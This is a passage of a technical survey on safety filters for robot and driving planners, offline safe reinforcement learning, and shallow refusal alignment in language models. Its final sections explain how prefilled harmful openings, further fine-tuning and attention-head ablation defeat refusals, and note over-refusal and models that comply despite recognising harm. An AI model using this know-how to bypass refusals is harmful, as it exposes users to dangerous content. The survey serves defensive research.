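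PC-Diffuser was tested on 68 simulated traffic scenarios from the nuPlan benchmark, chosen because the original planner had collided in all of them. It reduced the collision rate from 100% to 10.3%, while guidance left it at 74% and the three versions of SafeDiffuser left it at 79% to 89%. Any replacement can look better on scenarios chosen for the original planner's failures, but PC-Diffuser also raised the overall driving score on the full set from 0.83 to 0.88, so it probably caused fewer problems elsewhere than it solved.

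The collision rate rose to 16.9% when Ku and Lyu applied the filter only to the finished plan, and to 21.3% when they kept the filter but replaced the simulated controller with a method that ignored the car's dynamics. The full system took five times as long as the original planner and produced only two plans a second.

Ku and Lyu prove that a safe speed always exists, because a stopped car no longer approaches anything. The proof leaves out the other car's motion, so it holds only if that car is standing still. It also requires that the planner's own car can reach the required speed within one time step. Ku and Lyu attribute the remaining collisions to simulated drivers who surround the car. They also criticise filters that switch to emergency braking, which can be dangerous in dense traffic. Their own system also keeps to the planned path, so it can respond only by changing speed.

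### Further training on the constraint

PACT, by contrast, changes the policy itself. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, start with a trained diffusion policy for two-armed manipulation and a set of cost functions, such as one that rises when a gripper is about to poke a bottle. The ideal result of the training is

new probability of an action ∝ old probability × exp(−λ × cost),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With several costs, the exponent adds them up, each with its own λ. Like the evaluator that guided traffic simulations, this makes costly actions rarer but never impossible.

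The policy first practises the task. For each action it took, software adds noise and calculates which direction of change would lower its penalty. The network then learns to denoise as before, but with a shift in that direction. This cycle repeats with a gradually stronger penalty. When Wu and colleagues applied the full penalty at once, the policy drifted into unfamiliar situations and lost its ability to do the task. It could not recover because the training included neither the original demonstrations nor any reward for success.

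They report results for four policies, averaged over seven simulated tasks.

| Policy | Safe runs before | Safe runs after | Task success before | Task success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 41% | 65% | 45% | 73% |
| 3D Diffusion Policy | 32% | 41% | 27% | 43% |
| RDT-1B | 36% | 62% | 56% | 79% |
| π0.5 | 37% | 62% | 56% | 81% |

Safety and success rose together because violations in these tasks often cause failure. For example, a gripper that pokes a bottle may not pick it up. Both measures also rose in all four real-robot tasks, which included pouring water and fitting a heat sink to a graphics card.

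After training, the policy needs no cost calculation and no exact object positions. But even in the best average in the table, more than a third of runs have a violation. PACT also trains on situations the policy reaches during ordinary work, so a fallback that starts in rarer situations may benefit less.

### Fewer violations or hard enforcement

Wu and colleagues describe their method as reducing risk, not as a formal guarantee. They argue that this is acceptable because a filter that runs during operation needs to know where objects are, which often requires extra sensors. The cost of the filter therefore grows with every robot in a fleet, while most of the cost of training is paid once.

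*Constrained Diffusers*, by Zhang and colleagues, also relaxes the demand on individual plans. Two of its methods require only that the average of a constraint function g over all plans be at most zero. Suppose g is the distance by which a car overshoots a line, and is negative when the car stops short. If nine plans stop 1 m short and one runs 5 m past, the average is −0.4 m, so the plans meet the requirement even though one in ten crosses the line. Zhang and colleagues note that counting every stop before the line as zero would fix this. The average can then be zero only if practically no plan crosses.

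By contrast, Giaretta and colleagues argue that a single collision can be catastrophic, and Römer and colleagues hold that robots working around people need formal guarantees. In their view, fewer collisions on average doesn't show that the next motion is safe.

Much of this disagreement depends on how much harm one violation can do. If the worst outcome is a dropped bottle, halving the number of violations is useful even without a guarantee. If the robot is bringing a fork towards someone's face, halving them isn't enough, and hard enforcement is the better choice, provided that its assumptions hold. SAD-Flower and DiRecT need a solver to find a valid plan, and path-consistent filtering needs correct limits on how fast a person can move. A filter that receives the wrong position for a person's hand can also let through a motion that hits the hand.

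The two approaches can also work together, with further training making dangerous plans rarer and a filter stopping those that remain. JM2D's results suggest that this would help, since its filter had to intervene less often when the plans suited it. The filter would still need a fallback for when no valid plan exists. Path-consistent filtering always keeps a stop that has already passed the check, but it can do so only because someone has written the safety constraint as a formula. Where nobody can write one, engineers may have to learn the filter from recorded data.

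## Offline reinforcement learning from safe recordings

People may be able to mark the moments in a recording when something went wrong, even if nobody can write the safety constraint as a formula. Offline reinforcement learning uses recordings in which each step has a reward for progress on the task and a cost for any violation. An obvious way to get a safe policy is to discard the recordings with too many violations and copy the rest. Researchers tested this in 2023, and it worked on most tasks but not all. The policies below do ordinary tasks such as driving and running, but the same methods could train a fallback from recordings.

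### Copying only the safe recordings

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSRL, a benchmark with 38 simulated tasks in three suites. In SafetyGym and BulletGym, robots perform tasks such as running, circling or pushing buttons within safety limits. In MetaDrive, a car drives in traffic. The benchmark includes over 75,000 recorded runs from policies that the researchers trained under safety limits of varying strictness, so some runs are much safer than others.

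A policy meets the safety constraint if

average of (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T) ≤ κ,

where c₁ to c_T are the costs of the steps in a run and κ is the limit, which ranged from 10 to 80. Liu and colleagues divide the average cost by κ, so a normalised cost above 1 breaks the limit. Normalised reward is 0 for the lowest total reward on record for the task and 1 for the highest.

Two of the methods are BC-Safe, which applies behaviour cloning only to runs that met the limit, and BC-All, which clones every run. The table gives averages for the 23 tasks in the main results.

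| Suite | BC-All cost | BC-Safe cost | BC-All reward | BC-Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym | 2.30 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| BulletGym | 3.35 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| MetaDrive | 2.09 | 1.20 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

Copying only the safe runs lowered the cost in every suite, but usually lowered the reward too. BC-Safe's average cost on MetaDrive is over the limit because of one task, driving on difficult roads in sparse traffic. Its cost there was 3.25, compared with 1.80 for BC-All, which also copied unsafe driving. The paper does not explain this result. The difficult roads alone are unlikely to be the cause, since BC-Safe had costs of 0.40 and 0.22 on the same kind of road in denser traffic.

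BC-Safe's average cost is under the limit in each suite (0.75, 0.82 and 0.58), but its cost exceeds the limit on seven of the 38 tasks, reaching 3.38 at the highest. The claim in the paper's appendix that BC-Safe stays below 1 on all tasks conflicts with both the main table and the appendix's own table.

BC-Safe selects its runs without leaving a safety margin. If the limit is 20, a run with a cost of 19 counts as safe, but a policy that copies it with slightly more violations does not. Compounding errors can add further violations in long runs. SafetyGym and BulletGym define almost identical tasks in which a car drives in a circle. BC-Safe had a cost of 0.84 on the BulletGym version, but 1.38 and 3.38 on the two SafetyGym versions. Liu and colleagues attribute differences of this kind to SafetyGym's longer runs.

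A strict limit is harder still to meet. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) set the cost limit κ to 5 on the eight BulletGym tasks, and BC-Safe broke it on seven of them. Its worst costs were 4.50 and 4.72 times the limit. Five extra violations exceed a limit of 20 by 25% but a limit of 5 by 100%, and fewer recordings meet the stricter limit.

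### How a critic learns a false cost

Cloning requires no estimate of what will happen after an action. Methods that try to do better than the recordings do need one, and they usually get it from a critic. A cost critic Q(s, a) estimates the total future cost of taking action a in state s. Training moves this estimate towards the Bellman target

c + γ × Q(s′, π(s′)),

where c is the recorded cost of the step, s′ is the recorded next state, π(s′) is the action that the new policy would take there, and γ is slightly below 1, so that distant costs count for less. Everything in the target comes from the recording except π(s′) and the critic's own estimate for it. The recordings may contain no example of that action.

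Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistake extrapolation error. In a hypothetical example, a car is approaching a light that has just turned amber. Drivers in the recordings always brake in this situation.

| Action at the light | Recorded? | True future cost | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | Yes | 1 | 1 |
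| Accelerate | No | 10 | 0 |

The critic's estimate for accelerating is a guess, and here it is far too low. Accelerating also saves time, so the policy chooses it.

One step earlier, the driver turned onto the road that leads to the light. The turn itself had a cost of 0, and with γ at 0.9, its target is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0. The correct figure would be 0.9 if the policy braked at the light, but because the policy accelerates, it is 9. The critic therefore learns a false cost for the turn, even though the recording of it is accurate. One step before the turn, the estimate is again 0, while the true cost is 8.1. If the driver could have taken a side street with a future cost of 0.5, the critic would rank that street as more dangerous than the road to the light.

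Offline training leaves this error in place because the policy can't try the action. If it could, the car would run the light and incur the cost of 10, and that example would correct the estimate.

This can happen even when the critic's estimates aren't too low on average. Suppose ten unrecorded actions each have a true cost of 5, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 1.9. A policy that minimizes estimated cost will pick that action, though it is no safer than the others.

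Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the effect with rewards, where overestimates are the harmful errors. They trained a standard method on a million steps of expert control of Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. The policy soon took actions the expert never took, its estimated rewards grew without bound, and it failed to learn the task. In another test, two policies trained side by side on the same data, which only one of them had collected. The other did worse in every trial.

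### CPQ's opposite failures

According to Chemingui and colleagues, CPQ, one of the methods in DSRL, treats unrecorded actions as inherently risky and updates its reward critic using only safe transitions. Yet on the two CarButton tasks in SafetyGym, it had the highest costs of the seven methods that Liu and colleagues compared, 9.66 and 12.51, along with the highest rewards. In MetaDrive, it had an average cost of 0.05 and a reward of −0.06, both of which a car that hardly moved would produce. That reward is below the worst total on record.

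Liu and colleagues explain both results by errors in the cost critic. If the critic underestimates costs, training applies almost no penalty and the policy becomes unsafe, while if it overestimates them, nearly every useful action appears too dangerous. This fits the traffic-light example, but the explanation remains an inference because the paper does not report how accurate the critic's estimates were.

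The pattern recurred in later work. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used stricter limits and reported CPQ costs of 40.06 and 19.03 on the CarButton tasks. CPQ's average reward in MetaDrive was again −0.06.

### What staying near the data achieves

BCQ, the remedy from Fujimoto and colleagues, keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. A generative model proposes actions similar to those recorded for the current state, a second network adjusts them slightly, and the critic picks the best. At the traffic light, the model would propose braking, and the critic would learn the correct cost of 0.9 for the turn.

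"Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration" proves that, in deterministic problems with finitely many states and actions, a policy that stays entirely within the recorded data has no extrapolation error. It also proves that, in these problems, Q-learning with this restriction earns at least as much reward as the recorded behaviour from any recorded state. The proofs do not cover the neural networks that BCQ uses in practice.

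However, an accurate estimate of an action's cost does not make the cost low. BC-All stays as close to the recordings as it can and has no critic that could introduce errors, but it exceeded the cost limit in all three suites because it also copied the unsafe runs. BCQ-Lag adds a cost penalty to BCQ and raises the penalty while the estimated cost exceeds the limit. Its average costs were 2.88 in SafetyGym, 3.70 in BulletGym and 1.01 in MetaDrive.

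The choice of recordings therefore matters a great deal. Liu and colleagues removed low-cost runs that had earned high rewards, so most of the remaining high-reward runs were dangerous. This usually raised costs in BulletGym. In a separate test, they relabelled up to 10% of the high-cost runs as low-cost and successful, as faulty logging might. CPQ's reward in SafetyGym then dropped sharply and its cost increased.

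A critic cannot learn what a violation looks like from recordings that contain none. The learned evaluator for traffic simulation had this problem. It made collisions more frequent when its training recordings contained few failures.

### Average cost and safety at every moment

DSRL's constraint limits an average, whereas a constraint such as "never hit a person" requires that

c_t = 0 at every step t of every run.

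Suppose κ, the limit on average cost, is 10. A policy completes 19 runs without a violation and has a cost of 200 in the twentieth. Its average cost is 10, so it meets the limit.

Each of the benchmark's figures is also an average over three limits and three training runs. BC-Safe's cost on BulletGym's AntCircle task, for example, averaged 0.96, but it could have met the looser limits and exceeded the strictest one.

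Averaging over training runs hides a failure in newer results. Chemingui and colleagues' method, O3SRL, switches between five strengths of cost penalty during training and avoids the separate estimate of the policy's cost that many methods need. Its average cost met the limit of 5 on all eight BulletGym tasks, which no other method tested achieved. On DroneRun, the normalised cost was 0.68, with a standard deviation of 1.18 over three training runs. Costs cannot be negative, so at least one of the three policies must have broken the limit. The figures fit two policies with costs near 0 and one with a cost near 2.

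A very low average does say something about individual runs. If every violation costs at least 1, then

share of runs with a violation ≤ average total cost per run.

With a κ of 10, the right-hand side is 10 at a normalised cost of 1, so every run could contain a violation. At a normalised cost of 0.04, it is 0.4, so at most 40% of runs could contain one.

### Critics that track the worst future moment

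A feasibility critic, also called a reachability or hazard critic, estimates the worst violation still to come instead of the total. Let h be a number that is at most zero in a safe state and positive in a violation. The critic learns

V(s) = min over policies of (max over future time of h).

This is the safety value from Pandya and colleagues' work with the sign reversed. A state is feasible if V is at most zero, meaning that some policy could avoid every future violation. Keswani and colleagues set h to −1 for a step without a cost and 25 for a step with one. Their training target for an action in state s is

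(1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × max(h(s), V(s′)).

Extrapolation error can still affect V(s′), which should be the hazard of the safest action in the next state. A search over all possible actions would again find those whose hazard the critic underestimates. Keswani and colleagues therefore use expectile regression, which FISOR, a 2024 method, had already applied to this problem. It fits V only to the hazards of recorded actions and penalises overestimates more than underestimates. With a setting of 0.9, an overestimate counts nine times as much as an equally large underestimate, which pulls V towards the hazards of the safest recorded actions.

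For example, suppose half of the recorded actions in a state have a hazard of −1 and half have a hazard of 5. The ordinary average is 2, which would mark the state as infeasible although a safe action exists. The unequal penalty, which uses only recorded actions, gives −0.4 and marks the state as feasible.

Keswani and colleagues' method, FOCAL, trains its policy to increase reward in states that the critic marks as feasible and to reduce hazard in the others. In both cases, it penalises departures from the recorded action. At run time, the policy generates several candidate actions, 16 in one set of experiments, and varies them less when the critic's estimate is close to a violation. It then discards candidates with a positive hazard and executes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If none remains, it executes the candidate with the lowest hazard.

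FOCAL's average cost stayed within the limit on all 26 tasks tested, with a κ of 10 in SafetyGym and 5 elsewhere. Its average costs across the three suites were 0.39, 0.17 and 0.70, compared with 7.67, 10.58 and 3.21 for cloning all the recordings. On the CarGoal2 task, its cost averaged 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10 over three training runs, so here too at least one policy broke the limit.

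FISOR also met the limit on every task in this comparison. But Chemingui and colleagues found that it broke the limit on two BulletGym tasks with the same κ of 5. Its cost on DroneRun was 2.52 in their experiments and 0.55 in those of Keswani and colleagues. A pass in one set of experiments is therefore weak evidence that the next training run will pass.

Keswani and colleagues write that filtering "reduces, but does not eliminate, constraint violations". They point out that the filter can choose a safe action only if one is among the candidates and the critic identifies it as safe.

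### Barrier functions learned from recordings

Control barrier functions, which engineers used to keep diffusion plans out of obstacles, normally require a formula for safety and a model of the system's motion. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, learn the barrier function from recordings. They start from the rule

B(s) = min(margin in s, max over actions of B(s′)).

B is high only if the current state is safe and some action leads to a state from which the system can stay safe. The recordings must include the current safety margin, such as the distance to an obstacle. Training again uses expectile regression, this time favouring the best recorded next states, to avoid guessing about unrecorded actions.

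When the system runs, a solver uses B to filter proposed actions. This requires predicting how each action will change B, so Tayal and colleagues train another network to model the system's motion.

Tayal and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated ground vehicle with one fixed obstacle. A cloned policy completed 48.9% of runs safely on its own and 98.3% with the filter. FISOR reached 95.8%. The filtered policy's rate rose to 99.5% when the solver used the true equations of motion instead of the learned model, so most of the remaining failures seem to have come from errors in that model. When they used the learned model to help train the barrier function, only 94.6% of runs were safe. They attribute the drop to the model's predictions for actions outside the recordings.

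The method's proof that a safe system will still be safe after the next step assumes an exact barrier function and exact derivatives. Tayal and colleagues state that the learned function is not a verified certificate. With a 98.3% success rate, about 1.7% of runs are still unsafe.

### Inferring costs from bad examples

All of these methods need someone to label costs or margins. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) requires only that people can pick out some complete runs as bad, such as recordings of drivers running red lights. It combines a small set of these "non-preferred" runs with a large set of mixed ones.

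A network assigns each step a cost between 0 and 1. Training adjusts it so that bad runs have higher totals than mixed runs. For a bad run with total C_bad and a mixed run with total C_mixed, it raises

exp(C_bad) / (exp(C_bad) + exp(C_mixed)).

If the totals are 3 and 1, this is about 0.88. The training also makes the network's internal representations similar for steps from the same short stretch of a run, which lets it share what it learns between neighbouring steps. OSIL then trains a cost critic on the inferred costs and clones the mixed runs, with a penalty for actions that the critic rates as costly.

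On six DSRL tasks without their cost and reward labels, OSIL did nearly 2.8 times better on cost than the best competing method. Burnwal and colleagues report that it was about as safe as a method that had the true labels. Results worsened as they reduced the number of bad runs from 50 to 5, because the examples covered fewer kinds of bad behaviour.

OSIL's constraint is still an average, and it relies on two learned estimates instead of the real violations. The first is the inferred cost of each step. The second is the critic's forecast, whose training target includes the new policy's own next action, as in the traffic-light example. Cloning limits how far that action can stray from the recordings, but the same error can still occur.

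### Checking each action at deployment

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the estimate of future violations with a series of yes-or-no questions. Their method, MoViL, starts with the set of all states that are safe now. The next set contains the states from which some action leads to a safe state one step later, and each further set requires safety for one more step. For example, a car speeding towards a wall one metre away belongs to the first set, because it hasn't hit anything yet, but drops out within a few sets. In theory, the sets shrink towards the states from which the system can stay safe forever.

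A neural network learns each set from the recordings. It labels a recorded step positive if the step involved no violation and ended in the previous set. Wrongly removing a state is especially harmful because the state cannot be added back and its removal can make earlier states appear unsafe. MoViL therefore keeps any state that was followed in the recording by the required number of safe steps.

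Two more networks then learn which actions lead into the final set. When the system runs, a cloned policy proposes an action, and MoViL executes it if both networks score it at 0.99 or higher.

Wang and Zhang first tested the learned sets on a simulated car near a circular obstacle, where they could separately calculate which states were safe. MoViL labelled 0.42% of the unsafe states as safe and 0.62% of the safe states as unsafe. FISOR labelled no unsafe states as safe, but it labelled 5.52% of the safe states as unsafe. The 200,000 training steps included many starts close to the obstacle and random or extreme steering. Recordings of careful drivers would contain far less of both, so training on them might produce higher error rates.

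MoViL met the cost limit on all 17 BulletGym and MetaDrive tasks with a κ of 10. Its average normalised cost was 0.04 in BulletGym and 0.03 in MetaDrive, the lowest of the seven methods compared. CPQ averaged 0.12 in MetaDrive, but its reward was −0.06, compared with 0.58 for MoViL. If each violation adds at least 1 to the cost before normalisation, the inequality above implies that at most 40% of MoViL's runs in BulletGym and 30% in MetaDrive contained a violation. The actual shares may be much lower, but the averages do not establish that.

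Wang and Zhang also prove that the learned sets contain no unsafe states, under three conditions:

- The same action in the same state always has the same result.
- In every state that the method needs to keep, the recorded behaviour has at least some minimum probability of continuing safely.
- The networks' errors stay within fixed bounds in every state that the sets still contain.

With the settings in the experiments, the third condition requires that no estimated probability exceed the true probability by 0.1 or more. A test on held-out recordings can measure the average error but cannot rule out a larger error in a state missing from the recordings. The theorem covers only the sets, not the two networks that check actions.

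If the proposed action fails the check, MoViL's fallback generates nine variations of it and executes whichever of the ten a separate cost critic gives the lowest cost. The replacement does not have to pass the check, so if all ten actions would lead to a collision, the system still executes one. The cost critic also seems less reliable than the check. When Wang and Zhang let it choose every action in BulletGym, both reward and safety were worse than when it chose only after a failed check.

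## Language models that learn the opening words of a refusal

A language model's refusal is a fallback, unlike the ordinary tasks that the driving and running policies did in the offline experiments. Developers train it largely by behaviour cloning on example refusals. A model can reproduce these well by learning mainly how a refusal begins, because the first few words largely determine the rest. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls the result shallow safety alignment. A shallowly aligned model behaves safely when its reply opens with a refusal, but far less safely otherwise.

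### How training favours the opening

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next, based on the request and the reply so far. Refusal training reduces the loss

loss = −[log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + …],

where each probability depends on all the tokens before it. The loss has no term for which tokens decide whether the reply is safe.

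*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why the opening changes most. First, people who write example refusals put the refusal at the start. Second, the opening strongly influences what follows, since text that starts with "I cannot" rarely goes on to give instructions. Third, developers often penalise the model for departing from its original version, to preserve its other abilities, and changing only the first few tokens keeps that penalty small.

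The resulting openings vary little. When Gu and colleagues gave 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, 96% of its refusals began "I cannot fulfill" and the other 4% began "I apologize".

The penalty is usually based on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P departs from another, Q:

D_KL(P‖Q) = sum over tokens w of P(w) × ln(P(w)/Q(w)).

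It is zero when the two are identical. Suppose that a reply to a harmful request can open only with "Sorry" or "Sure". The original model chooses "Sorry" 10% of the time, and safety training raises this to 90%. With P as the trained model and Q as the original, the divergence at the first token is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76.

Suppose the reply has begun with "Sure". The original model continues with "here" 90% of the time and "but" 10% of the time, and the trained model does so 85% and 15% of the time. The divergence at this second token is only about 0.01. Although the trained model usually refuses, it continues a reply that starts with "Sure" almost exactly as the original would.

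Ordinary training does little to correct this. Qi and colleagues point out that people don't naturally write examples that start to answer a harmful request and then refuse. Reinforcement learning could in principle penalise a bad continuation, because it scores replies that the model generates itself. But if the model opens with "Sorry" 99.9% of the time, only one reply in a thousand gives it a chance to learn what to do after "Sure".

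### Trained and original models compared

Qi and colleagues measured the divergence between the safety-trained and original versions of two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They prepared harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. At each position in an answer, they compared the two versions' probabilities for the next token, given the request and the answer up to that point. For both models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

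They then tested how much a refusal opening could reduce harmful replies without any safety training. They made the original models begin their replies with a refusal phrase, let them write the rest, and used GPT-4 to judge whether the finished replies were harmful.

| Model and opening | Harmful replies, Llama-2-7B | Harmful replies, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no set opening | 68.6% | 85.4% |
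| Original, "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| Original, "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| Original, "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Safety-trained, no set opening | 0% | 2.1% |

With the longest refusal opening, the original Gemma produced harmful replies slightly less often than its safety-trained version. It could complete a refusal without safety training because refusals are common in ordinary text. A safety test that poses harmful requests directly therefore can't distinguish a model that avoids harmful content from one that has only learned to start with an apology.

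A low probability for a harmful answer can hide the same weakness:

P(harmful answer) = P(its first token) × P(the rest, given the first token).

If training cuts the probability of an answer's first token from 0.9 to 0.001 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 0.8, the probability of the whole answer falls from 0.72 to 0.0008. But if anything causes the first token to appear, the model still completes the answer with probability 0.8. Qi and colleagues argue that several known ways of defeating refusals work by getting the model past its usual opening.

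### Two repairs from 2024

The first repair trains the model to recover. Qi and colleagues built a set of 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, the reply contained the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and then broke off into the refusal. The other half were ordinary refusals. Training raised

log P(refusal | request, start of the harmful answer).

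They gave this 20% of the weight in training. The other 80% went to reproducing the model's earlier answers to harmless requests, so that the model would stay useful.

Training a language model to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer resembles Zhang and colleagues' fix for robot policies, which disturbs a demonstrator's actions and records the intended ones. The start of the harmful answer is the disturbance, and the refusal is the correction.

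When a reply from Llama-2-7B-Chat already contained five tokens of a harmful answer, the model went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases before the repair and 2.8% after it. With 40 tokens, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The repair helped less against an automated attack on the wording of the request, where the rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. It also made the model slightly less useful. In a general comparison with an older OpenAI model, judges preferred the repaired model's answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before the repair.

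The second repair protects the opening words of a reply when someone trains the model further. Such training can quickly undo refusals. After further training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 88.9%. Training the original model instead to summarise conversations, a harmless task, raised the rate to 23.4%.

Qi and colleagues' method multiplies the training signal from each token by

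w = 2 / (1 + (P_new/P_old)^β),

where P_old is the token's probability in the safety-trained model and P_new is its probability in the model as it now stands. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as training makes the token more likely. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones. If training has made one of those next four tokens ten times as likely, its weight drops to about 0.02, so it hardly changes further. A later token would keep a weight of about 0.89.

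With this protection, the rate of harmful replies was 4.6% after training on the harmful examples and 3.2% after training on summaries. Summary quality barely fell, but Llama's accuracy on arithmetic problems was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary training. Gemma showed no such loss. Unlike recovery training, this method leaves the alignment shallow and protects the few tokens that the alignment depends on.

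### Why later tokens change less

In 2026, Lyu, Cai and colleagues, in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offered a mathematical explanation. An autoregressive model is one that predicts each token from the tokens before it. Lyu and colleagues call such a model consistent on a set of texts if, for every text and every ε above zero, there is a position t_c after which

P(next token | text so far) > 1 − ε.

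Once a text is under way, the model predicts each later token with near certainty. They assume the original model has this property on both the refusals and the harmful answers in the safety data. For the explanation to work, t_c must also come early in the reply.

When training raises the probability P of a token, it pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − P. If the original model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.05 as the first token, 1 − P is 0.95. Later in the refusal, the model may give the right token a probability of 0.99, so 1 − P is only 0.01. Training therefore mostly changes the opening of the refusal.

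Lyu and colleagues prove that the training signal at late positions is at most proportional to the square root of ε and stays small throughout training. The proof assumes a fixed number of sufficiently small training steps and limits on how sharply the model's predictions can change with its parameters. It covers cloning and direct preference optimisation, a common way to train on pairs of better and worse replies, but not reinforcement learning on the model's own replies.

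Lyu and colleagues' measurements support only a weaker version of the assumption. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, for refusals and harmful answers alike, but it levelled off at about 0.5, not close to 1. They argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings can mean the same thing. But a probability of 0.5 leaves a push of 0.5, about half the push on "Sorry" in the example, and at an ε of 0.5 the theorem's bound no longer implies any reduction. The theory gives a plausible reason for the pattern but doesn't predict how strong it will be in a real model.

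Learning to recover from a bad start may not be enough, because a model may also continue harmful text that appears later in a reply. To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover from harmful starts of 50 tokens. The rate of harmful replies was 3.8% when the start was 25 tokens long and 20.9% when it was 100. When the harmful text came later in the reply, the rates were 18.4% and 34.3%. Training the model to recover from any point in the reply cut the rates for later harmful text to 2.7% and 5.9%, but did not help with harmful starts, where the rates were 6.5% and 21.2%.

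### Evidence on newer models

Most of these results come from small open models released in 2023 and 2024. *ShallowDefend* (2026) says the alignment of current language models is still shallow, but it cites 2024 work by Qi and colleagues for this.

*Beyond Token Positions* (2026) extends the pattern to diffusion language models, which fill in a whole reply over many denoising steps. Words such as "sorry" appeared within the first 8% of the steps and mostly near the beginning of the reply. This is weak evidence that the models' alignment is shallow, since a deeply aligned model might also begin with an apology, and the word's position doesn't show what the model would do without it.

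Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six newer commercial models in August 2026 on 7,664 prompts from public test sets. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini opened 32.8% of its replies with a stock refusal phrase, but two other models used as judges classified only 20.9% of its replies as refusals, because it often went on to answer. By contrast, Anthropic's Opus 5 used a stock opening in 7.0% of its replies but refused in 11.5%, often in conversational language.

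In these two models, unlike in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the opening no longer reliably predicts the rest of the reply. This doesn't settle whether their alignment is deep. Qi and colleagues' comparison requires the token probabilities of both the trained model and its original, which outsiders can't obtain for the leading commercial models. The 2026 results therefore show that alignment remains shallow in some open models, but not whether it is shallow in the most capable models.

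### The refusal cliff in reasoning models

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them time to identify a harmful request. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, examined what happens inside such models during that time. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations h at one token and estimates the probability of a refusal:

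refusal score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

The probe, with w and b trained on 256 examples, was right on more than 95% of held-out examples.

In poorly aligned models, the score rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request, then leveled off about as high as in well-aligned models. The score fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, where the model writes a fixed marker that closes its reasoning. Yin and colleagues call this fall the refusal cliff. Well-aligned models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, had little or no cliff.

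Yin and colleagues traced the fall to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Switching off about 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful replies below 10%. They don't recommend this as a permanent fix, because the same heads may serve other purposes and the rest of the network can partly compensate.

Instead, they used the cliff to choose training examples, selecting the 700 of 40,000 safety examples with the largest gap between the plateau and the final score. Training on these 700 reduced harmful replies on one test set from 32.0% to 5.0% in one model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in another. Training on all 40,000 reduced the rates to 2.5% and 1.0%, so fewer than 2% of the examples provided most of the benefit.

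The cliff suggests that a model can recognise that a request is harmful and still comply. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites other studies in which models encoded harmfulness and refusal separately. If so, teaching a model to recognise more kinds of harm won't help unless that recognition also affects its answer. Similarly, a model can refuse a request in words but still carry it out with its tools.

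The probe is less conclusive than the experiment with the attention heads, where switching off the heads changed the replies. The probe's examples of refusals came from harmful requests and its other examples came from ordinary conversations, so it may partly detect a dangerous topic rather than a coming refusal. A falling score also isn't always a sign of trouble. In *First Token Matters* (2026), a related signal fell at the first token of the reasoning, and in one of two models it also fell for harmless requests.

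### Reasoning about the request first

One response to shallow alignment is to make the model assess the request before it commits to a response. *RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a small model's reasoning concerned safety. For the most complex harmful requests in one test set, the share was 24.8% when the model refused and 6.4% when it complied. Part of this difference may arise because a model that is going to refuse naturally writes more about safety, rather than because reasoning about safety leads it to refuse.

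Wei and colleagues also analyze a simplified theoretical model in which a request mixes one harmful idea with k harmless ones. They prove that the number of safety reasoning steps needed to refuse grows at least in proportion to k. A fixed sentence of caution would then be enough for simple requests but not for complicated ones.

The method first trains the model to begin its reasoning with a safety analysis. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for matching the detail of the analysis to the complexity of the request, with a lower reward if the analysis is too long. A separate reward depends on the final reply, which matters because of the refusal cliff, since a good analysis is useless if the model doesn't follow it in the reply. On a set of disguised harmful requests, the method reduced a DeepSeek model's rate of harmful replies from 68.7% to 5.6%.

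*ShallowDefend* also trains the model to assess a request before deciding whether to refuse it. The training changed token probabilities throughout the assessment, and changed them most around the token that states the decision. After that token, the probabilities of the trained and untrained models gradually converged. The rest of the reply thus still depends heavily on the decision, even though the model now considers the request first.

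### Refusing harmless requests

A model can also refuse when it should help, an error called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, which means to stop a running program.

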